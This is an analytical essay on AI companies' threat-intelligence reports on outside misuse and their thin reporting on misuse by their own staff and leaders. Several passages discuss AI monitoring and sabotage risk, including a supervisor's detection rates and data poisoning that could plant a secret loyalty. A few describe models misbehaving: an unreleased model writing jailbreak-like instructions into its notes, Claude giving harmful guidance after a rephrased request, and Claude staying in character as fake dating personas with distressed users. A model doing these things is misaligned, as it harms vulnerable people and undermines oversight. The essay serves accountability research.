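# AI developers' reports on outside misuse and their silence on misuse from within

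## The two kinds of misuse and the question they raise

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, regularly publish reports on who misused their products, how the company found out and what it did about it. These are usually called threat-intelligence reports. Most consist of case studies, each about one actor or operation, typically state hackers, propagandists or fraudsters. The same companies publish very little of this kind about misuse by their own employees, executives or directors.

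Two events at OpenAI in 2026, about five weeks apart, illustrate the contrast. On 25 August the company published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), a full investigation of ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia. Outside readers can check much of it. The users prompted in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their origin, and generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. They rated the operation's impact at the lower end of the third of six categories, and admitted that they could not tell what tied a handful of real people in Israel to the operators.

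On 1 October, Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, allegedly for passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the departures. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct but did not specify what information the three had mishandled, or how.

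The two events are not equivalent, because the alleged offence in the second was a breach of information rules rather than misuse of a model, and an employer may have good reasons to say little about people it has dismissed. The fair comparison is between the channels OpenAI uses to report each kind of misconduct. It reports misuse by outsiders in a standing series with a settled method and a public archive. It has no comparable series for the people who build and run its models, and it addressed the dismissals in a reply to reporters. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* also mentions a new framework under which the company publishes examples of unauthorised actions by its models. CBS News counted six such reports, including one about an unreleased model that wrote "jailbreak-like instructions" into its own notes.

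### Outsiders, insiders and leaders

Outside misuse is harmful use of a model by customers, account thieves or others who do not work for the developer. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google's threat-intelligence group found that underground services now resell unauthorised access to powerful models.

Misuse from within is harmful or unauthorised use of a model, or secret alteration of it, by people who work for or run the developer. The definition has to include alteration because some of these people can change the model as well as prompt it.

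An insider is anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to a developer's internal systems. A foreign agent who takes a job at an AI company is an insider, but a hacker who steals an engineer's password is an outsider. Models now act inside these companies too. Such a model is called an "AI insider", and "insider" alone means a person.

Leadership means the executives, founders and directors who can direct staff and change or waive the company's rules. That power can be concentrated in a few people. *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the 2024 version of the company's rules on catastrophic risk, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that version, the chief executive and one other officer made the final decision on whether a model was safely short of a dangerous level of capability, and they also decided questions of deployment. The company undertook to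 seek feedback from internal and external experts.

Internal deployment is use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release and with fewer restrictions than customers face. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation, according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted by CBS News. Customers cannot misuse an unreleased model, so only insiders could, apart from thieves and any outside testers.

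### Rule-breaking, private ends and lawful influence

People who discuss misconduct at AI companies often fail to distinguish between an employee who breaks company rules, leaders who use the company's models for their own ends, and a company that uses its influence in lawful but contested ways.

The employee's case is the simplest, because the company has written the rule and can say whether someone broke it. But not every broken rule involves misuse of a model. An engineer who uses an internal model to write malware for a friend breaks a rule and misuses the model. The three researchers, if the allegation is right, only broke a rule. Whether they did any harm is a separate question. Yeni Şafak, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that the outside organisation was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive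 Information* adds, citing the BBC, that the company did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot check that from what OpenAI has released. A tally of rule violations would therefore mix real abuse with disputes over confidentiality, and the employer would decide which was which.

The company's rules are not a reliable test of misuse by its leaders. Suppose a chief executive has staff use an unreleased model to compile profiles of critical journalists, or to plan a fight with the board. The staff have followed instructions, and the executive may have had the power to approve the use, so nobody might have broken an internal rule. The use could still be harmful, and it could be unauthorised under a standard the executive does not control, such as the law, a director's duties or the policy the company imposes on its customers. The definition of misuse from within therefore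 covers "harmful or unauthorised" use, not only unauthorised use.

Lawful but contested influence is different, as one of OpenAI's threat reports shows. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. Users in one cluster posed as Americans and posted comments claiming that new data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had a stake in the argument. Its investigators called the debate legitimate, acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns, and found almost no engagement with the posts, which they put in the lowest category of impact. They still published their findings, and described American AI infrastructure as a foundation of the country's technological leadership.

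It is hard to call OpenAI's publication of such a report misuse. OpenAI acted lawfully and under its own name, and whether the effect was harmful depends on political judgements about which reasonable people differ. A critic might say that the report taints domestic opponents of data centres by association, while a defender would answer that the accounts were fake and the public ought to know. Covert influence operations violate a narrower standard, that people should not deceive others about who they are. A company that lobbies or publishes openly meets that standard, whatever its message.

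The case would be different if leaders had a model secretly altered to give customers favourable answers about data centres, because secret alteration is misuse from within. Without something like that, a comparison with the threat reports has to deal mainly with employees who break the rules and leaders who use models for private ends.

### Where the threat report came from

AI companies took over the threat report from social media, where a reasonable starting point is 27 April 2017, the date of a paper by Facebook's security staff. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017) widened the company's idea of abuse. Until then, Facebook's security work had dealt with hacked accounts, malware, spam and scams. The paper added attempts to manipulate civic debate, which it called "more subtle and insidious forms of misuse" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Facebook admits coordinated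 groups used its site to sway public opinion*). It attributed most false amplification less to automation than to coordinated people who spent their time running inauthentic accounts (Euromaidan Press, *Facebook to counter Kremlin-style info interventions in election campaigns*, 2017).

Reports of individual takedowns followed. In April 2018 Stamos announced in *Authenticity Matters* that Facebook, after months of work, had removed 70 Facebook accounts, 65 Instagram accounts and 138 Pages controlled by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation. That July the company closed 32 more Pages and accounts without naming anyone, and Stamos, in a post that Facebook (2018) later republished, discussed how hard it is for a company to decide when to publicly link suspicious activity to a particular group or government. In *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, Facebook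 explained its principle of removing accounts for the behaviour of the people behind them, not for what they posted.

By the time it published its *Threat Report* on the years 2017 to 2020, Facebook had removed more than 150 covert operations. It listed governments, commercial firms, politicians and fringe political groups, foreign and domestic, among those who ran them. The reports then became routine. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, lists four quarterly reports for 2024. In its *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), Meta even linked a network of 39 Facebook accounts and 26 Instagram accounts to people associated with the US military.

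OpenAI brought the practice to AI on 14 February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the company, working with Microsoft, had terminated the accounts of five state-affiliated groups, two tied to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and run basic coding tasks. OpenAI promised to keep informing the public about such actors "when warranted". A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind.

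OpenAI's reporting on misuse draws on that of social media companies, partly through Ben Nimmo. He co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, led investigations at the research firm Graphika and then headed threat intelligence at Meta, according to the biography in OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI*. At Meta he co-wrote *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023). He joined OpenAI in February 2024, the month of its first report. The Washington Post's *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels* says the hire was widely seen as an attempt to avoid the platforms' earlier mistakes over elections. The impact scale he uses at OpenAI dates from his time at Graphika, according to the Sun Journal's reprint of the same profile. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024)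 credits years of threat reporting by the platforms and says that the company is publishing its findings "as other tech companies do".

### What the form assumes

The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) typically describe the actor, the actor's behaviour, the text the model produced and the impact, in that order. Meta (2026) says its own reports aim to inform others about threats and to hold the actors accountable by exposing their operations in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly refers to a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of the company's services.

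Developers who report misuse of their "services" assume that the adversary is an outside account holder, whom the company knows only through what the account does. The steps in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* follow from this assumption. The team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is behind it where possible, bans the accounts, strengthens its safeguards and shares what it has learned. Meta dealt with even the people behind the network it linked to the US military as users of Facebook and Instagram.

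Little of this applies to insiders. Much of the skill in a threat report goes into working out who is behind the activity, using clues such as the language of the prompts or the hours when an account is active. When the suspect is an employee, the company usually knows the name already and needs to establish whether the person had permission. Banning an account does little to stop someone who can alter the model or approve another person's access. If the suspect is an executive, the investigators may report to the person they are investigating.

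Threat teams may also investigate their own colleagues. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator*, a job advertisement, describes a team that pursues adversaries who try to compromise the company's systems or misuse its models, which could include a malicious employee. But Anthropic's September 2026 report lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, and discusses them as users of Claude, the company's commercial model.

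### Two questions and three views

How large is the gap between the two bodies of published work, and what explains it? The size is hard to establish because outsiders can't tell why a company has published nothing about misuse by its staff. The company may have had no cases, or it may have had cases that it didn't detect or didn't disclose.

One view is that the gap leaves a grave risk unstudied, because insiders have the freest access to the strongest models and are best placed to build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Another is that misuse from within should be handled differently, because a personnel case raises privacy, employment law and security issues that a company may do better to settle in private. By contrast, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that a warning about a foreign operation helps others avoid it.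 The most suspicious view is that companies avoid research that implicates them.

That suspicion predates the present dispute, and it was once directed at the reports on outsiders too. In 2024 the Sun Journal quoted a critic who said Nimmo had "certain incentives to downplay the impact" of what he found. The views also don't all conflict. Whatever caused the gap, it could be leaving a grave risk unstudied. The appeal to different handling and the charge of avoidance do compete as explanations, though a company could have a sound reason for its silence and also find it convenient.

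## What the companies report about misuse by outsiders

OpenAI has published more reports on outside misuse than Anthropic or Google. It published the first in February 2024, others in May and October of that year, and then one every four months from February 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

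Since then OpenAI has also published shorter reports on one or two operations at a time. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers a case from early August 2026, in which criminals in the Cambodian town of Poipet used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. Later that month, OpenAI reported on the Russian campaign for the International Burke Institute. Paganini (2026) writes in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that the campaign's operators also used a fake "sovereignty" index to push pro-Russian narratives.

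OpenAI's latest report, of 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russians ran a fake think-tank in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that Polish coverage of one event prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI put the Russian operation in the fifth of its six impact categories, higher than it had placed any operation before.

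Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and a long one in September 2026. The latest covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It has 42 cases with their own headings, in seven harm areas: surveillance (ten), influence operations (nine), conventional weapons (six), illicit distillation (six), cyber operations (five), biological misuse (five), and scams and fraud (one). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and Anthropic calls it illicit when a rival does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

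Google's threat-intelligence group published reports in January and November 2025 and in February and May 2026. It later published *From Prompting to Autonomy*. Anthropic notes that Google also covered distillation in 2026.

The table sets out the reports whose cases can be counted, with Google's series alongside.

| Company | Date | Cases | Who or what they concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2024 | 5 | State-affiliated hacking groups |
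| OpenAI | June 2025 | 10 | Covert influence, cyber threats, social engineering, scams, deceptive employment schemes |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | 7 | Four covert influence operations, two scams, one likely Chinese attempt to approach US officials and analysts |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | 2, in separate reports | Scammers in Cambodia; Russian influence operators |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | 2 | Russian and Iranian influence operators |
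| Anthropic | November 2025 | 1 | A suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 42 | State agencies and their contractors, criminals, spyware vendors, propagandists, weapons developers, scientists, rival AI labs |
| Google | January 2025 onwards, five reports | No comparable count | Hackers, sellers of unauthorised access, distillation |

These counts are approximate. The contents page of OpenAI's February 2026 report lists eight case studies, but the entry on romance scams only introduces the two scam cases that follow, which leaves seven operations. Anthropic's headings vary in scope. One covers three separate Iranian propaganda institutions, and another covers four people producing material for Russian state media. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold fake access to Claude has a code name but no case heading of its own.

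OpenAI also says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that OpenAI has studied 30 influence operations since early 2024, though a cryptocurrency news site is a weak source for that figure. One company's "network" may be several "cases" at another, so a total across companies would mean little.

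### How a case is made

A case from September 2026, labelled GTG-04001, illustrates the six steps that Anthropic gives for its work, from detection to sharing. It concerns a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

The detection began with a tip to Anthropic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. Anthropic credits outside tips for only two of its nine influence cases. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform, and it led Anthropic to a Kenyan who was mass-producing political posts. OpenAI also receives leads from other companies. It began one of its February 2026 investigations, into a Russian-origin account writing about African politics, after hearing from Meta. Automated detection matters more in other areas. Anthropic's first biological case started when a classifier,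 a program that screens requests, blocked one for help with a grant application.

When Anthropic's staff investigated the tip, they found that the user, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, was using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. The user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned these into scripts and posts that looked like the work of local journalists. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which of the station's staff to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the criteria for judging staff, the user gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which the user wanted in order to provoke action by the security forces. The user then used anonymous sources instead.

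Anthropic concluded that this user was the local media coordinator for Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner and that Russia's foreign intelligence service is believed to have taken over in late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner had already reported that Wagner created and funded the station, and its reporting confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic calls this independent confirmation, and it probably is, in the sense that the project would have had no access to the company's account data. But the project had also sent the tip, so this is not the same as a third party reaching the conclusion unprompted.

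Anthropic then removed the account and the organisation behind it. It added automated detection of similar behaviour to its safeguards and published its findings, with a table of the media outlets involved. It placed the operation's impact in the fourth of six categories, because the station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it. None of its other influence cases was rated as high.

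A ban may do little to disrupt an operation. In another September case, a consultant probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local machines with other models, and the ban did not affect its deployment. The operator of a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude returned within days of a ban in May 2026. Refusals may not stop an operation either. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

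### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also published one study of a larger group of users, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

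Most of the users wanted help with preparation, and 574 of them (69%) used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to another inside a network the attacker has already entered. This group was also the most worrying, averaging 56.4 on the authors' risk scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The study's main finding depends on its scoring scale. Guru and colleagues add three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. A conventional risk formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Because the study adds its components instead, a user who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a meaningful score. The drawback is that the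 score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

On this scale, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The authors read this as a sign that attackers are giving AI more of the work inside live networks, but acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. A change in Anthropic's safety classifiers could also affect the score, which is partly based on them. The 832 accounts may not be representative, because they include only banned accounts that Anthropic's investigators understood well enough to identify the techniques used.

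The study also counts each account as one actor, which is probably wrong in some cases. In an influence case from the September report, a single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. If attackers do the same, the study counts some people several times.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match), as did the number of techniques a user tried. The espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because the attackers had Claude chain the stages of an attack and carry them out largely on its own.

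### What the reports cannot show

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. Its ten surveillance cases and one fraud case therefore don't show that surveillance is more common than fraud among Claude's users. The biological cases give some idea of how much a selection leaves out. Anthropic published five, but a sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harmful use.

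The companies also can't report what they don't detect. Some customers use Claude under arrangements in which nobody keeps the content of their conversations, and the service for virologists used one of these to hide what its users were doing. In other cases, each request looks innocent on its own. A Russian procurement manager trying to get European goods past trade controls asked Claude for supplier lists, tender documents and emails requesting quotes.

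Attribution is harder still for an outsider to check, because much of the evidence is account records that only the company holds. Anthropic often states how sure it is. It has "low confidence" that the person who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. These labels are useful, but readers have to take them largely on trust. In the biological cases, Anthropic withholds the institutions, the countries and some of the agents involved because the people are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. That is a fair reason, but nobody outside the company can test its judgement that the work was worrying.

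Reports of influence operations are easier to check because the operations publish their material. In one of the February 2026 cases, OpenAI found that a Russian-linked user had generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and it traced six of them to different accounts on X. Anyone with access to X could have examined the same posts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57, and OpenAI concluded that the size of an account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI. Outside work sometimes supports reports of other kinds of misuse too. Anthropic's account of a commercial surveillance platform matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which drew on a leaked brochure from the same vendor.

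Investigators also often learn about an operation from people with reasons to exaggerate. Scammers in one OpenAI case appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but the company relied mainly on the scammers' own inputs for this and could not verify it. CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, the Russians in the October 2026 case asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their other claims, and it did not disclose how many accounts were involved or who ultimately ran them.

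The companies admit failures of their products. Anthropic describes a Chinese police academy student who asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the student rephrased the request, it gave usable guidance that named ten private citizens. In the fraud case, a network of dating apps used Claude to run thousands of fake personas. Claude stayed in character even when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and even when its reasoning recognised the harm, as it did in a few of the sampled exchanges. These admissions make the reports more credible as accounts of outside misuse, although each company still decides which failures to describe.

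### Whether any of the actors worked for the publisher

Anthropic's September 2026 report and OpenAI's February 2026 report describe 49 cases in total, and neither company identifies the actor in any of them as its own employee, contractor or executive. These are only two of about twenty reports in the three series, so the rest may include such a case. The study of 832 accounts can't be used to extend this finding, because Guru and colleagues anonymised their data.

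Several of the actors were insiders at other organizations. Nimmo and colleagues included deceptive employment schemes among the ten cases of June 2025. A fraudulent remote worker who uses ChatGPT to win a job under a false identity becomes an insider at the company that hires them but remains an outsider to OpenAI. Similarly, the employee of a Russian state-owned broadcaster who had Claude write on-screen captions was an insider at the broadcaster, and the Chinese state information security officer in a case about the surveillance of religious leaders was an insider in the government, but neither was an insider at an AI developer. Counting such people as examples of misuse from within would confuse an insider problem at the victim or employer with one at the developer.

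A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which insiders at Anthropic already had. The group tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed. The group did steal access keys belonging to Anthropic's customers, but the company says its own systems were not compromised.

The September report comes closest to describing misconduct inside an AI developer in its distillation cases, which concern Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers to customers as Kimi's. Some requests contained sensitive material, including live credentials from major Chinese companies. Anthropic also says that staff at Zhipu, another Chinese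 developer, gave up on Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American one because they judged the safeguards weaker. These detailed allegations about staff conduct at named AI companies come from a competitor with a commercial interest in stopping it.

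## What the companies publish about misuse by their own staff and leaders

Anthropic has published specific allegations about staff at two Chinese competitors. It has published much less about what its own staff and leaders do, or could do, with its models, and the same is true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three companies' publications on this subject are of four kinds: statements of concern about insiders or about the power of AI companies, rules and planned controls, risk assessments, and empirical studies or case reports. Anthropic's are unusually detailed. They include many statements of concern and planned controls, but the risk assessments deal mostly with what models might do on their own, and case reports about insiders are very rare.

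### Statements of concern

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. It lists the actors who might use such AI to seize power, naming the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments, other states with large data centres, and then AI companies. Amodei admitted that naming AI companies was awkward for someone who runs one. He included them because they control data centres, train the strongest models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach many millions of people every day. He worried that a company could use its products to manipulate its own users.

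Anthropic makes a related point in the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, the public document it uses to shape the model's values. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic argues that people who seize power have usually needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. If AI does that work instead, this check disappears unless the AI can refuse too.

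But this protects only against insiders who use a model trained to refuse. Anthropic also makes variants that refuse less often, mainly to test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series assessing catastrophic risk from all the company's models, reports that an automated audit of one such variant found almost no overt refusals, even when the instructions told the model to refuse. Anthropic doesn't generally use these variants for coding or ordinary advice. Still, the constitution would do little to stop an employee who had access to one or the means to train another.

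OpenAI committed earlier, in its 2018 Charter, to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. In its Model Spec, the counterpart to Claude's constitution, it also committed not to let its models be used for mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation. The wording doesn't exempt OpenAI's leaders, but the Charter doesn't explain how anyone outside the company would find out if they broke it.

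### The clause about the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), the company's rules on catastrophic risk, contains the most far-reaching passage about leaders. It calls on AI developers to show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. A developer would have to account for internal tools that are less restricted than its products, and for unauthorised changes to its models. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by controls or monitoring that make it hard for staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round it.

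The passage about the chief executive is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic hasn't promised to follow it. The policy is built around a table that lists, for each level of AI capability, what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry recommendations because, if one developer paused to put such measures in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

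The recommendation also applies only once AI has largely automated research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons plausibly related to automation. In July 2026 the company clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress were slowing down. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research, and give great opportunities to whoever controls the models, before the recommendation took effect.

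Anthropic does make commitments for two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model beyond the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry recommendations, and will delay development until it has that argument or loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction. Neither commitment mentions the chief executive, so it's unclear whether the argument would have to cover misuse by him.

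The company's own plan for the same threshold is less ambitious but more concrete. Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from the constitution. It would publish noteworthy findings in its risk reports and have at least one external party review them. If Anthropic carries this out, it could produce something close to a threat report on its own people.

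### What Anthropic has scheduled and what it leaves out

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to be "moving toward" this full monitoring, which it calls "eyes on everything", by 1 January 2027. It describes such goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. It also plans to have a system by the same date that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, but the first version will look for cyberattacks on some of the company's products, which are outside misuse.

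Two other entries in the roadmap concern the secret alteration of models. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the process it began to sign all internal token traffic, the text fragments passing into and out of its models. This ought to make it harder for an insider to substitute an altered model unnoticed. So far it has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

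The other entry is less encouraging. Anthropic checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against the constitution, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. A recent repeat also flagged nothing. Stopping the routine checks may be a sensible use of resources, but a sample could easily miss a small amount of planted data, so the results don't rule out a careful insider giving a model a secret loyalty.

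In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that its current ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections for its stronger models, has to withstand. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

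The company has given two different reasons for this. In 2025 it argued that the protection wasn't warranted, because few employees could steal a model and people seeking weapons were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak, a technique for defeating a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it said that defending against such insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far. Both statements concern theft. Anthropic does have controls that would hinder a dishonest employee, including a requirement that a second person approve access to weights, but an executive misusing a model on the company's own computers is a different problem from theft.

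The rules on reporting misconduct have a similar gap concerning the chief executive. Staff can report breaches of the scaling policy anonymously to recipients including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent provision for complaints about the chief executive, who together with the officer makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If a complaint proves justified and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic undertakes to notify the board promptly, but says only that it "may" notify the public.

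OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written rules that would restrain insiders, though mostly to protect models from theft. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a security level that barred people outside the core research team from accessing a model's weights on their own authority, apart from approved exceptions. In September 2025 the company extended the framework's safety reviews to some large internal deployments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and AI's ability to improve itself. These categories describe what a model can do, so they are relevant whoever is using it. But neither framework has a separate category for misuse by the company's leaders.

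### Risk assessments

Anthropic's first published assessments of internal risk covered risks from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the chance that the company's models would act against its wishes in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly excluded threats in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) contrasted that report with Amodei's essay of the previous month, which warned about human risks. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

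The February *Risk Report* is broader, covering sabotage by models, automated research and two levels of chemical and biological weapons. It is also the best place to compare how Anthropic treats dangers from its models and dangers from its people.

| | Sabotage by models | Misuse by staff or leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the report | A 45-page chapter | Brief remarks, mainly in appendices on security |
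| How it might happen | Eight pathways, each with mitigating factors | No list of pathways |
| Monitoring | An AI supervisor, tested on four sets of examples | Security systems aimed partly at malicious insiders, with no test results |
| What monitoring found | No action that would contribute significantly to a pathway | No result given |
| Risk rating | Very low but not negligible | No separate rating |

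Anthropic describes its monitoring of models in enough detail for an outsider to criticise it. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor checks at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands in the company's coding tool. It raises about 10,000 alerts a week. Another model filters out common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute, 98% of 46 from another outside group, and all five real transcripts that Anthropic had altered to include sabotage.

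The supervisor is meant to catch Claude misbehaving. It might raise an alert if an employee told Claude to do something harmful and Claude complied, but Anthropic didn't report testing that. A few employees had also opted out, for example because they worked with private user data.

The passage most relevant to misuse by people is a paragraph on the security team's systems, which Anthropic says are "oriented toward catching outside cyberattackers and malicious human insiders". They may also help with misbehaving models. The company reports that these systems have detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. It doesn't report whether they have ever caught a malicious insider, although that is one of their main purposes.

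The unpublished version may contain more, since Anthropic withheld an entire appendix for public safety. The chapter on sabotage also acknowledges human involvement once. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards could work less well against a model whose training data a competent person had poisoned, because the data might include detailed instructions on how to act and coordinate. This resembles the problem of a secret loyalty, but the passage refers to a "human adversary" and doesn't discuss whether that person might be an employee.

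### The assessment of automated research

The February chapter on automated research comes closer to discussing the abuse of power by leaders. Anthropic warns that much faster research under human control could upset the balance of power within nations as well as between them. It thinks the stakes could be several times those of any other threat in the report. Yet the chapter is only five pages long, and its example of a dangerous actor is an authoritarian government with a growing lead in AI, not an AI company.

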